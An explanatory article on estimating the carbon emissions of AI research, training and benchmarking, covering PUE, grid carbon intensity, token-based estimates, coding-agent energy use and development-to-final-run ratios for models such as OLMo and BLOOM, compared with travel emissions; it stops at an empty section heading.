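# Emissions from AI research and benchmarking compared with travel and other discretionary energy use

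## Energy, emissions and external costs

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) uses electricity because researchers run computers for hours or months to build and test a model. Power stations that burn coal or gas to supply this electricity release carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, as do cars and aircraft. Most people have a much better sense of what a flight or a long drive involves than of what an AI experiment involves, so both critics and defenders of AI tend to describe its emissions in terms of travel. Whether such a comparison is fair depends on the units it uses and on which computing and journeys it includes.

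### From electricity and fuel to emissions

Electricity is usually measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. AI researchers do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Nvidia's H100 GPU draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, according to *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), so a GPU-hour at full power on that chip uses 0.7 kWh.

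GPUs run in data centres, which use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency, in its overview *Artificial intelligence*, puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts (a megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts) and the biggest AI sites at more than 100. Some of that power goes to cooling or is lost in the building's own equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Operators who answered the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reported an average PUE of 1.52, which means 0.52 kilowatt-hours of overhead for every kilowatt-hour the computers used.

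That average gives an old server room the same weight as a giant new site. Weighting sites by size lowers the figure to 1.36, according to the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and new buildings often reach 1.3 or better. For AI work in a large modern data centre whose operator publishes no figure, these lower values are probably the better guess. PUE measures only the building's efficiency, not that of the machines inside it, so a site full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

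Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) expresses an amount of any greenhouse gas as the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a century. A kilogram of methane, for example, counts as roughly 28 kilograms of CO2e. Average emissions worldwide are about 6.7 tonnes of CO2e per person per year. *What Has Been Done to Reduce Luxury Consumption?* (Pathak, Creutzig and Gupta, 2025) uses this figure as its benchmark for comparing countries.

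Carbon intensity, the CO2e that a grid releases for each kilowatt-hour it supplies, links electricity use to emissions. It depends on what the local power stations burn. Morrison and colleagues used a figure of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour from the local utility for their computers in Texas. They used zero for one model they trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectric power. The carbon footprint of the same experiment can thus range from almost nothing to substantial, depending on where it runs.

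Operational emissions come from generating the electricity that runs the hardware. Analysts calculate them by multiplying the computers' electricity use by power usage effectiveness (PUE) and by the grid's carbon intensity. On the Texas grid, with the PUE of 1.2 that Morrison and colleagues assumed there, each kilowatt-hour used by a GPU leads to about 0.4 kilograms of emissions.

Embodied emissions come from making the hardware, and analysts spread them over its working life. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, an international standard for software emissions, gives the example of a server that lasts four years and whose manufacture released 1,000 kilograms, or about 28 grams per hour of use. Morrison and colleagues estimated 13 grams per hour for a single GPU. Their estimate is uncertain because Nvidia had not published the emissions from making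 its chips, so the researchers borrowed a figure of 3,700 kilograms for an eight-GPU server from earlier work and assumed a four-year life.

Emissions from cars and aircraft that burn fuel can be calculated directly from litres of fuel rather than kilowatt-hours, because the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as carbon dioxide. Gössling and colleagues (2019), in *Can we fly less?*, estimate that a low-cost flight uses 3.5 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 kilometres, or about 28 litres for the 815 kilometres from Stockholm Skavsta to Bremen. Emissions from electric cars and trains, like those from computers, arise at the power station and depend on the grid. Manufacturing vehicles also produces emissions, known as embodied emissions. Including the manufacture of GPUs but not aircraft biases the comparison against AI, while the opposite omission biases it in AI's favour.

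### Costs that fall on other people

A researcher pays for the electricity an experiment uses, and a traveller pays for a ticket, but neither price necessarily covers the harm that the emissions do to other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and is not included in its price. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of a factory whose smoke lowers the quality of life in a nearby home. The factory's owner weighs wages, materials and sales but not the neighbour's loss, and so produces more than would be best for society.

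Sometimes the parties can settle the matter themselves. A landlord, for instance, might pay a factory to pollute less and recover the money through higher rents. Helbling explains that such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and good information on both sides. Greenhouse gases meet none of these conditions, since nobody owns the atmosphere and billions of people bear the damage. Economists therefore usually turn to taxes or other public policy for climate change, and try to put a price on a tonne of carbon.

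Externalities can also be benefits. Research is a standard example, because a discovery adds to general knowledge and helps people who paid nothing for it. AI research may therefore have uncounted benefits from its results as well as uncounted costs from its emissions. A holiday flight also has an external climate cost, but most of its benefit goes to the passenger.

A kilogram of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever activity produced it. The gas stays in the air long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so a kilogram from a Texas power station adds as much warming as a kilogram from a car in Sweden, whether the electricity was used for a cancer study or a video game. An experiment and a flight can therefore be compared in kilograms of CO2e, although aircraft also have warming effects at high altitude beyond those of their carbon dioxide.

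The damage from water use and air pollution depends on where they occur, so a single global total is a poor measure of it. Many power stations evaporate water, as do the cooling systems of some data centres, and the amount varies by site. Morrison and colleagues assumed 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for the power supply of their Texas site and 3.10 litres for that of a second site in Iowa. Each litre also matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Soot and other pollutants from a power station mainly affect the people who live downwind.

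Cooling a data centre by evaporating water on site can reduce its energy use and carbon emissions but increase its water use. Because this method cools efficiently, it often goes with a lower power usage effectiveness (PUE), according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis of the twenty largest data-centre operators.

### Which AI computing counts as research

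Building and using an AI model involves several kinds of computing. In development runs, which come before the final version, developers try out different settings, such as how fast the model should adjust to its training data (a hyperparameter search), or remove one component to see whether it matters (an ablation). They also train small models, later discarded, to predict how a large one will behave. Some runs fail. Final training is the long run that produces the model the developers keep. Evaluation means running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, to measure what it can do. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the model to answer users.

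When comparing AI research with travel, it makes sense to count development runs, final training and evaluation, but not serving. The electricity a company uses to answer millions of customers goes towards operating a product. Counting it as research would be like counting the fuel an airline burns each year as part of designing the aircraft.

The boundary around research emissions is unclear in some cases. The final training of a commercial chatbot is both an experiment and a manufacturing step, and no obvious rule divides its emissions between the two. Evaluation looks technically the same as serving, since a finished model responds to inputs in both cases, but they differ in who sends the inputs and why. A scientist who has a chatbot write code for an experiment is one of the chatbot's users, although the emissions arguably belong to the experiment.

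The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces a standard that divides the same computing by responsibility. A model's providers get one score for developing, training and deploying it, and its users get another for running and monitoring it, so that each group has a number it can act on. Research falls mostly under the provider score, but an outside group that benchmarks a released model would seem to fall under the user score, even though its work is plainly research. Neither score can therefore be used to measure the emissions of AI research without some adjustment.

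### What "discretionary" means

Comparisons of this sort usually set AI against discretionary activities, meaning roughly those that people could choose not to do. The term's meaning varies by field, and in transport statistics it has little to do with a trip's importance. The Federal Highway Administration's *Trends in Discretionary Travel* (2019), which draws on a national survey of US households, includes shopping, errands, visits to friends and recreation, but also trips to the doctor or dentist. It excludes travel to work and school because those trips go to a fixed place at a scheduled time.

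In *Can we fly less?*, Gössling and colleagues treat leisure as the main driver of discretionary flying and list conferences under business travel. But they doubt that the type of trip is enough to determine whether a flight is necessary, because how much people value a flight also depends on their experience, their stage of life and the situation.

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue separated emissions that people need for survival or a decent life from those that serve inessential or even frivolous ends. He argued that it would be unjust to ignore this difference and cut emissions wherever doing so is cheapest. Pathak and colleagues instead define luxury consumption by who does it, mainly high-income households, rather than by its purpose. Most AI experiments fit badly into either scheme. People don't need them for immediate survival, but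 "luxury" poorly describes a test of whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Holiday flights, conference trips and benchmark runs differ in how easily they can be avoided. A holidaymaker can stay at home or take a train somewhere nearer, and the loss is mostly personal. A conference trip may be optional for a professor with a secure post, who could watch the talks online, but much less so for a doctoral student who needs to meet future employers. A laboratory that intends to release a model can hardly avoid some testing, but it can choose how many tests to run, how often to repeat them, and whether to repeat work that another group has already published.

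Only a broad definition covers all these cases. An activity is discretionary if whoever decides on it could drop, shrink or replace it without leaving a basic need unmet. Much valuable activity is discretionary by this definition, including most science. Calling an activity discretionary means that people have room to choose, and is not a judgement of its value.

### Per what, and compared with what

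Any emissions figure also needs a functional unit, the thing to which the analyst assigns the emissions. For travel, it might be one passenger's return trip or one kilometre by car. For software, the Green Software Foundation suggests units that range from a single request to a user or a benchmark. A careless choice of unit can greatly change a comparison. If a report equates an experiment's emissions with those of "one flight" and the aircraft has 180 passengers, the claim could refer to one passenger's share or the whole plane's emissions, which differ by a factor of 180. Similarly, "one model" might mean a single training run or a project with hundreds of runs.

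Emissions from electricity use are also ambiguous, because they can be counted as the average per unit or as marginal emissions, which are what one more unit of activity adds. If a grid gets half its power from wind farms, which emit nothing, and half from gas plants, which emit 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the average is 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. When someone runs a dishwasher that uses one more kilowatt-hour and the wind farms are already producing all they can, a gas plant burns more fuel and emits an extra 0.4 kilograms. On a windy night, when the grid has more wind power than it can use, the same dishwasher might add almost nothing.

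Marginal emissions seem to be the right measure for a decision because they describe what changes if someone acts, but they are hard to determine. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, explains in its *Marginal Emissions Primer* that several power plants may respond to one increase in demand. One plant might raise its output by 130% of the increase while another cuts back by 30%. In *From power markets to reality*, an article for the grid-data company Electricity Maps, Corradi (2025) accepts that marginal figures are right in theory but argues that nobody can observe them. With thousands of dishwashers running, no one can tell which of them made a plant burn more fuel. This objection is convincing for a single appliance or a short experiment but weaker for a large training run, where, as Morrison and colleagues point out, a sudden jump in demand can force operators to start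 up fast-responding fossil-fuel plants.

The Green Software Foundation permits either average or marginal emissions figures, so two careful analysts can follow the same standard and publish different results for the same experiment. The same is true of travel. One more passenger in an empty seat adds only a little fuel to a flight that would have left anyway, far less than an average share of the flight's fuel. Over time, though, airlines schedule more flights if more people buy tickets, just as utilities build more power stations if data centres keep growing. Comparing an average figure for an experiment with a marginal figure for a seat would make emissions from flying look close to zero, and the reverse could make emissions from AI look too low.

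## Estimating the emissions of one experiment

Researchers who run experiments on computers they control can estimate the emissions with a few multiplications. Those who use a company's model over the internet cannot see the hardware, so they have to make a much rougher estimate from the amount of text the model processed.

### From GPU-hours to CO2e

The calculation starts with the number of GPU-hours the experiment took. Eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours. The count should include time when the GPUs were idle, waiting for data or for another program, because nobody else could use them then.

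The next step is to find out how much electricity those GPU-hours used. Ideally the researcher logs the power draw throughout the run. Otherwise, multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed draw per GPU gives an approximate figure. Morrison and colleagues write the standard formula for operational emissions as:

CO2e = P × PUE × CI

P is the computers' electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and CI is the grid's carbon intensity in kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Last, the researcher multiplies the GPU-hours by an hourly rate for embodied emissions, such as the 13 grams that Morrison and colleagues estimated, and adds the result.

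This gives the emissions of one run, but a published result often depends on many runs. Advocates of "Green AI", who want researchers to value efficiency as well as accuracy, describe the cost of a result as:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is the result, such as a claim that a model trained in a certain way reaches a certain accuracy on a benchmark. E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, H is the number of hyperparameter experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling E, D and H multiplies the computation needed for the result by eight. The relation is simplified because some settings increase the computation per example and a model may go through its data more than once.

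Morrison and colleagues say that developers usually report E · D, the compute for one training run, and leave out H, the number of runs during development. Their own OLMo language models took hundreds of development runs.

### A worked example

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ranks them on leaderboards, gives a simple estimate for evaluation runs in its documentation page *C02 calculation*. The page assumes a server in Northern Virginia with eight H100 GPUs, each drawing its maximum of 0.7 kilowatts, for a total of 5.6 kilowatts. The Virginia grid emits 269.8 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so an hour of evaluation emits about 1.5 kilograms (5.6 × 0.2698).

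That formula leaves out the building's overhead and the manufacture of the hardware. A PUE of 1.2 raises the result to 1.81 kilograms, and embodied emissions of 13 grams for each of the eight GPUs bring it to 1.92. An experiment that occupied the server for a full day would emit about 46 kilograms.

The server's location affects the estimate far more than either addition. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that write software, lists carbon intensities of 35 grams per kilowatt-hour for Sweden, 283 for Europe on average, 384 for the United States and 589 for Poland.

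| One hour on an eight-GPU H100 server | Calculation | CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone, Virginia | 5.6 × 0.2698 | 1.51 |
| With a PUE of 1.2 | 5.6 × 1.2 × 0.2698 | 1.81 |
| With embodied emissions as well | 1.81 + 0.10 | 1.92 |
| The same, in Sweden | 5.6 × 1.2 × 0.035 + 0.10 | 0.34 |
| The same, in Poland | 5.6 × 1.2 × 0.589 + 0.10 | 4.06 |

Embodied emissions make up about 5% of the total in Virginia but nearly a third in Sweden, where generating electricity emits much less.

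The 13-gram rate is based on an old guess about manufacturing emissions, but newer data support it. Morrison and colleagues assumed that making one GPU emits 463 kilograms, while Nvidia now estimates 164 kilograms for an H100 card. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, adds 25 to 40% to Nvidia's figure for the rest of the server and the building, and assumes that the card is busy only half the time over four years. This gives 12 to 13 grams per hour of use. The agreement is partly luck, because the idle time offsets the lower manufacturing figure.

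### Estimating from tokens

Researchers reach most commercial models through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their program send text to the company's model and receive a reply. They can't record GPU-hours, but the provider bills them by the token, a word or piece of a word, so they know how many tokens they used. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, turn that number into emissions by way of the arithmetic the model performs:

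Operations = 2nN

An experiment takes roughly 2nN operations, where n is the number of active parameters (the internal numbers the model uses to process each token) and N is the number of tokens in the prompts and replies together. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Dividing the operations by 6.77 × 10^18, the number a chip can do with one kilowatt-hour as inferred from Nvidia's data, gives the electricity in kilowatt-hours. Multiplying that by 0.384 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a US average, gives the CO2e.

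McGinness and colleagues applied this to a news report that an OpenAI engineer had processed 210 billion tokens in a week. If n was 50 billion, the model would have performed 2.1 × 10^22 operations, using about 3,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and producing about 1,200 kilograms of emissions.

The value of n is a guess, because companies rarely publish it for their commercial models. McGinness and colleagues chose 50 billion because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with similar benchmark scores, has about that many active parameters. But models with similar scores can differ greatly in size. Vartziotis and colleagues used a registry that puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 200 to 600 billion, which would make the estimate 4 to 12 times as high. McGinness and colleagues therefore offer the method only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

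Converting operations into energy may be an even larger source of error. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a two-GPU server running a 27-billion-parameter model. The 2nN method predicts about 0.03 joules per token for a model that size, but the server used 0.92 joules per generated token, even when many simultaneous requests kept it busy. The energy used to read the prompts explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, so the chip does much less arithmetic per kilowatt-hour than its specification suggests.

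Factors derived from published energy figures avoid this problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* sets default values of 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens for a large, efficient provider, and about twice as much for an unknown one. The 2nN method with n at 50 billion gives only 0.015 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens. The defaults have a weakness too. They are based on Google's energy figure for a typical prompt, but Google gave no token count for that prompt, so the framework assumes 500.

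### A day of coding-agent work

Coding agents use far more tokens than chatbots. An agent reads files, writes code, runs it and looks at the results, and at each step the software sends the whole conversation back to the model. The provider caches the model's earlier calculations, so processing the same text again takes less computation.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the electricity used by his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a query with 100,000 input tokens uses 40 watt-hours. He assumed that energy use per token is proportional to Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output as for input, and a tenth as high for cached input as for regular input. By his estimate, his median session of about 592,000 tokens used 41 watt-hours. The 2nN method gives about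 9 watt-hours for the same session. He estimated that he used about 1,300 watt-hours on a median day, with two or three agents running at once for several hours.

Couch calls this estimate "napkin math", and prices are a poor guide to energy use because they also reflect business strategy. He checked it by applying the same electricity use per dollar to all of Anthropic's revenue, which implied that the company would need about 85 megawatts to serve its customers. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated that it used more than 80 megawatts, so the figure is probably not wrong by a factor of ten.

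At the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour that Watershed uses, Couch's day emits about 0.44 kilograms, the same amount the Virginia server in the worked example emits in 14 minutes. Hunner, in *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, gets 0.7 kilograms by assuming that data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than average.

A simple text query uses very little energy by comparison. Google put the median Gemini text prompt in 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours, Epoch AI estimated 0.3 for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34. Couch's day of coding equals more than 4,000 such queries. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. A figure for "an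 AI query" is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a description of the task.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather was a heavier user than Couch and consumed more energy. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), he analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this took 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9, or about 370 kilograms of CO2e over a year.

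The largest uncertainty is how much energy it takes to reread cached text, which made up about 95% of the tokens in a ten-week log of one engineer's work studied by Vartziotis and colleagues. EcoLogits, a widely available estimation tool, leaves out input and gave about 10 kilowatt-hours for the whole workload. The model built by Vartziotis and colleagues includes rereading the cache and gave about 250 kilowatt-hours. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for such long conversations. EcoLogits' estimates are almost certainly too low for agents, because rereading text uses energy. Vartziotis and colleagues acknowledge that their own figure is at or near the high end of the plausible range.

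Dividing each estimate by the number of tokens gives 10 watt-hours per million tokens for EcoLogits, 15 for the 2nN method, 53 for Hausfather's central estimate, 69 for Couch's median session, and about 250 for the model of Vartziotis and colleagues. Hausfather's and Couch's results are not independent, since both assume that cached text uses a tenth as much energy as fresh text. For a typical coding workload, 50 to 250 watt-hours per million tokens seems the most defensible range.

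Token counts can also be a misleading guide to which system uses more energy. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares three coding-agent systems, and the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy. Energy use also depends on hardware. Luo and colleagues measured about 830 watt-hours for each software problem their agent attempted, on a server with no other users. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small model on a consumer device used about 3 watt-hours for a failed attempt at the same kind of problem, though that model solved fewer than one problem in five.

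### Common errors and how to spot them

Assuming that GPUs always run at full power usually overstates their electricity use. An energy total that exactly equals the GPU-hours multiplied by the chip's rated maximum power is a sign of this error. Hugging Face's formula makes this assumption, as did Meta's reports on its Llama models. Morrison and colleagues found that H100s drew just over 600 watts while training but only about 100 while saving a copy of the model. Running agents keeps GPUs less busy than training does. In Luo and colleagues' coding tests, two GPUs with a combined maximum of 1,200 watts together averaged 785.

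Measuring only the GPU underestimates an experiment's energy use. This is easy to do by accident because Nvidia's software reports only GPU power, so any study that cites only that software probably has this gap. Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings missed 41 to 45% of their server's energy, which went to CPUs, fans, power conversion and other parts. That share may be unusually high, because their server had two large CPUs for only two GPUs. Watershed's framework puts CPUs, memory and network hardware at 10 to 20% of a typical server's power. Multiplying by PUE does not correct for the missing energy, because PUE covers only the building's overhead.

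These two errors can cancel out. If the eight GPUs in the worked example average 600 watts each and the rest of the server accounts for 15% of its power, the server draws 5.6 kilowatts, the same as Hugging Face's figure. If the rest accounts for 43%, the server draws 8.4 kilowatts.

Ignoring idle time also makes an estimate too low. The energy of all the logged runs then adds up to less than the cluster's electricity meter recorded. GPUs can be mostly idle during a run. While Luo and colleagues' agent ran shell commands or tests, the power draw of the two GPUs fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs kept working. Servers also idle between runs, when companies keep spare ones switched on for busy periods. Google includes the energy used by these idle servers in its per-prompt figure, but many academic studies do not.

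Researchers can also overestimate a commercial service's energy use if they test a model with one request at a time, because the service handles many requests together. Luo and colleagues' server used 3.2 times as much energy per token at one request per second as at sixteen. Their agent, which ran alone and had to wait for its tools, used 63 times as much per token as the fully loaded server. Watershed cites research that found such tests overstate the energy use of commercial services by 4 to 20 times.

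Buying renewable energy can reduce a company's reported emissions to zero. Companies may report location-based emissions, calculated from the local grid, or market-based emissions, which credit them for clean electricity bought under contract. Watershed's framework cites 11,390 tonnes for training Llama 3.3 by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method.

Dividing reported emissions by reported electricity often shows which method a company used. Google's figure of 0.03 grams for a 0.24 watt-hour prompt implies 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is well below the US average and consistent with the market-based method Google used. The same division can also expose mistakes. The framework lists the Llama total beside 7.0 million GPU-hours, which would imply 2.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour even if the GPUs ran at full power. A coal plant emits at most half that, so the total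 probably covers more training than those hours.

The location-based figure is the better starting point for a comparison with travel because it reflects the power stations that supply the site. But contracts for clean power can help pay for new wind or solar farms, so the framework recommends publishing both figures.

It is harder to tell afterwards whether an estimate used average or marginal intensity, but one based on a single annual figure for a whole country almost certainly used an average. Vartziotis and colleagues themselves used such a figure. To use marginal figures, they would have needed to know where and when Anthropic's servers handled each request. For large loads that keep growing, some analysts prefer a long-run marginal rate, which counts the emissions of the new power stations that utilities build in response. In its framework, Watershed considers this rate more suitable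 in theory for AI data centres but notes that few people use it and that experts dispute the method.

### Measuring tools

CodeCarbon, an open-source Python package, automates most of the calculation. It runs alongside an experiment, reads or estimates the power draw of the computer's parts, and multiplies the energy used by the carbon intensity of the local grid. Morrison and colleagues used it to take measurements while their models answered requests, and checked it against their own power logs. McGinness and colleagues built a tool on top of it called carbonbenchmark, which also measures how quickly a model's accuracy improves relative to the carbon it emits.

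Researchers can measure a whole server's electricity use by combining readings from several sensors. Luo and colleagues used Nvidia's energy counters for the GPUs, Intel's for the processors and memory, and the server's own sensors for the total. The two sets of processor readings agreed to within 0.6%. The team had no external power meter, which would have given a stronger check.

Users of commercial models have only their logs to work from, and these can lead them to overcount or undercount tokens. Claude Code writes several lines for each reply and repeats the full token count on every line, so adding up the lines would have given Hausfather about 2.2 times his actual total. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the main log records only the last step. Vartziotis and colleagues found that this left out nine-tenths of the tokens used in such handovers, although correcting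 it raised their energy estimate by only about 5%.

### Choosing where and when to run

Of the easy ways to cut an experiment's emissions, running it on a cleaner grid saves the most. Carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between regions of the United States, according to Watershed. By Vartziotis and colleagues' higher estimate, the ten weeks of coding they studied would have emitted about 10 kilograms on the Swedish grid and 147 on the Polish one. Training runs and large batches of tests are well suited to running in a distant region because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. A researcher who rents servers can usually pick the region, but a chatbot's users generally can't.

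Running an experiment when the grid is cleaner can reduce its emissions. Suppose a grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 200 at midday, when solar panels supply much of the power. A ten-hour run on the eight-GPU server, with a PUE of 1.2, uses about 67 kilowatt-hours. Excluding embodied emissions, it would emit 27 kilograms at the higher rate and 13 at the lower. The real saving would often be smaller because few runs fit entirely into the cleanest hours, and leaving the server on until cleaner power is available cancels some of the saving.

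Both calculations use average carbon intensities, so they may overstate the emissions savings. If a gas plant would meet the extra demand at midday as well as in the evening, delaying a job saves little. Moving a job to a country with plenty of hydropower saves less if that country would otherwise have exported the electricity to a neighbour that burns coal.

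## Counting model development, including failed runs

A full account of a research project covers every job from the first experiment to the release, including the runs that failed.

### Adding up a project

The best record is usually the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's GPUs to jobs, because it lists crashed and cancelled jobs as well as finished ones. Developers can add up the GPU-hours for all these jobs, include any hours when GPUs were reserved but idle, and convert the total to emissions as they would for a single experiment.

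Suppose a team spends 10,000 GPU-hours on its final run, 5,000 on trial runs, 2,000 on runs that crashed and 1,000 on evaluation. The Virginia server in the earlier example emits about 0.24 kilograms per GPU-hour. At that rate, the final run emits 2.4 tonnes and the whole project 4.3 tonnes.

A run can be hard to assign to one project because it may shape several models, and counting it under each would inflate the total. Treating a series of related models as the functional unit avoids this problem. Abandoned work is harder to assign, since developers may have used what they learned from a failed model in the next one.

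### The OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, develops OLMo, a series of open language models. Morrison and colleagues estimated the emissions from building these models, and believe they were the first to report the environmental impact of a language model's development runs. The models have between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters and were each trained on 1.7 to 5.6 trillion tokens.

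Most of the computing ran on Jupiter, a cluster in Texas, but the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on Augusta, in Iowa. Each run used between 2 and 128 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The team logged GPU power on one server several times a second and scaled the result up to all the servers in the run. For Augusta, they used a PUE of 1.12 and a carbon intensity of about 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the Texas figures.

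| Part of the project | Electricity (MWh) | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 813 runs | 459 | 159 |
| Final training | 913 | 312 |
| Making the hardware | not counted | 22 |
| Total | | 493 |

In the 813 development runs, the researchers looked for ways to keep training stable, compared starting values for the parameters, tested mixtures of training data, and trained small models to predict how large ones would behave. The runs took 680,000 GPU-hours. An average run therefore occupied one server for a little over four days and emitted about 200 kilograms. About 70% of the development emissions came from work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

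Development thus emitted about half as much as final training. The true proportion is arguably higher, because the 312 tonnes for final training include six models that the team trained for internal experiments and never released. Moving their 29 tonnes to development raises the proportion from about half to two-thirds. The 312 tonnes include no emissions for the model trained on the hydro-powered LUMI supercomputer. Training that model used 149 megawatt-hours, which would have added about 50 tonnes on the Texas grid.

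Morrison and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because they measured only the GPUs' power. If the servers' other hardware used 15% of their power, in line with Watershed's framework, the project's total would rise from 493 to about 575 tonnes. If it used 43%, as on the server Luo and colleagues measured, the total would be about 850 tonnes. The estimate also leaves out emissions from transporting and disposing of the hardware.

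### BLOOM

BLOOM is an older open model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience research collaboration trained on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. The paper that introduced it, *BLOOM* (2022), puts its final training at 433 megawatt-hours and 25 tonnes of emissions. Emissions were low for such a large model mainly because the local grid released only 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a figure given in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models. At the US average of 0.385 kilograms, which Meta used for its own models, the same electricity would have caused 167 tonnes of emissions.

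Researchers who studied BLOOM's footprint also counted emissions from manufacturing the hardware and from the electricity the cluster used while idle. This roughly doubled the total to 50 tonnes, according to Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, an essay that defends AI against exaggerated claims about its emissions. As in the earlier Swedish example, clean electricity makes manufacturing a larger share of the total.

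Masley lists failed experimental runs among the things the 50 tonnes cover, but this is probably a mistake. *BLOOM* attributes about 37% of the project's emissions to the final run and the rest to intermediate training runs, evaluation and similar work. Including that other work would raise the 25 tonnes for final training to about 67, before counting any idle time or hardware. If it carried the same overheads as the final run, the whole project would come to roughly 135 tonnes, more than five times the final training figure.

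### The ratio of total development to the final run

Few developers publish such records, so analysts often multiply the final run's computation by a standard ratio. The best-known ratio comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University. It estimates that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

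Cottier and colleagues had few cases to draw on. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 14% as much computation as the largest one, which implies a ratio of at least 1.14, and other experiments must have raised it. The developers of OPT, an open model from Meta, put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. For Meta's AI computing as a whole, another study estimated half as much experimentation as training. BLOOM's 37% implies a ratio of 2.7. Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit at 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

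Later evidence from companies suggests much higher ratios. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings in which two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its models and typical prices for GPU time, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

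| Project or company | Total as a multiple of final runs | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.5 | Electricity |
| OPT | about 2 | Cost, by the developers' estimate |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | Emissions |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | Spending on computing |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | Spending on computing |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | Spending on computing |

The company ratios are uncertain. OpenAI's total of $5 billion comes from press reports on documents for investors, which included a projection for the end of the year. To reach it, Epoch AI had to guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of GPUs, the length of the run and the hourly price give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give about $1.2 billion.

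The ratios also differ in scope. OLMo's covers the work behind one series of models, while OpenAI's includes basic research, generating artificial training data, and models the company never released. Some of that spending was for products still years away. Spending probably also overstates the electricity used for experiments, because a rented GPU costs the same when idle between runs but draws far less power. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do.

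For a single open model, a ratio of 1.5 to 3 fits the evidence best. For all of a leading company's research, the ratio is probably well above 3, but how far above is unknown when measured in electricity.

The computation used for final training runs can fall while the total used for development grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably more for its total development. The company's projected spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Comparing only the final runs would suggest that OpenAI's research was using less computing.

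### GPT-4 and Grok 4

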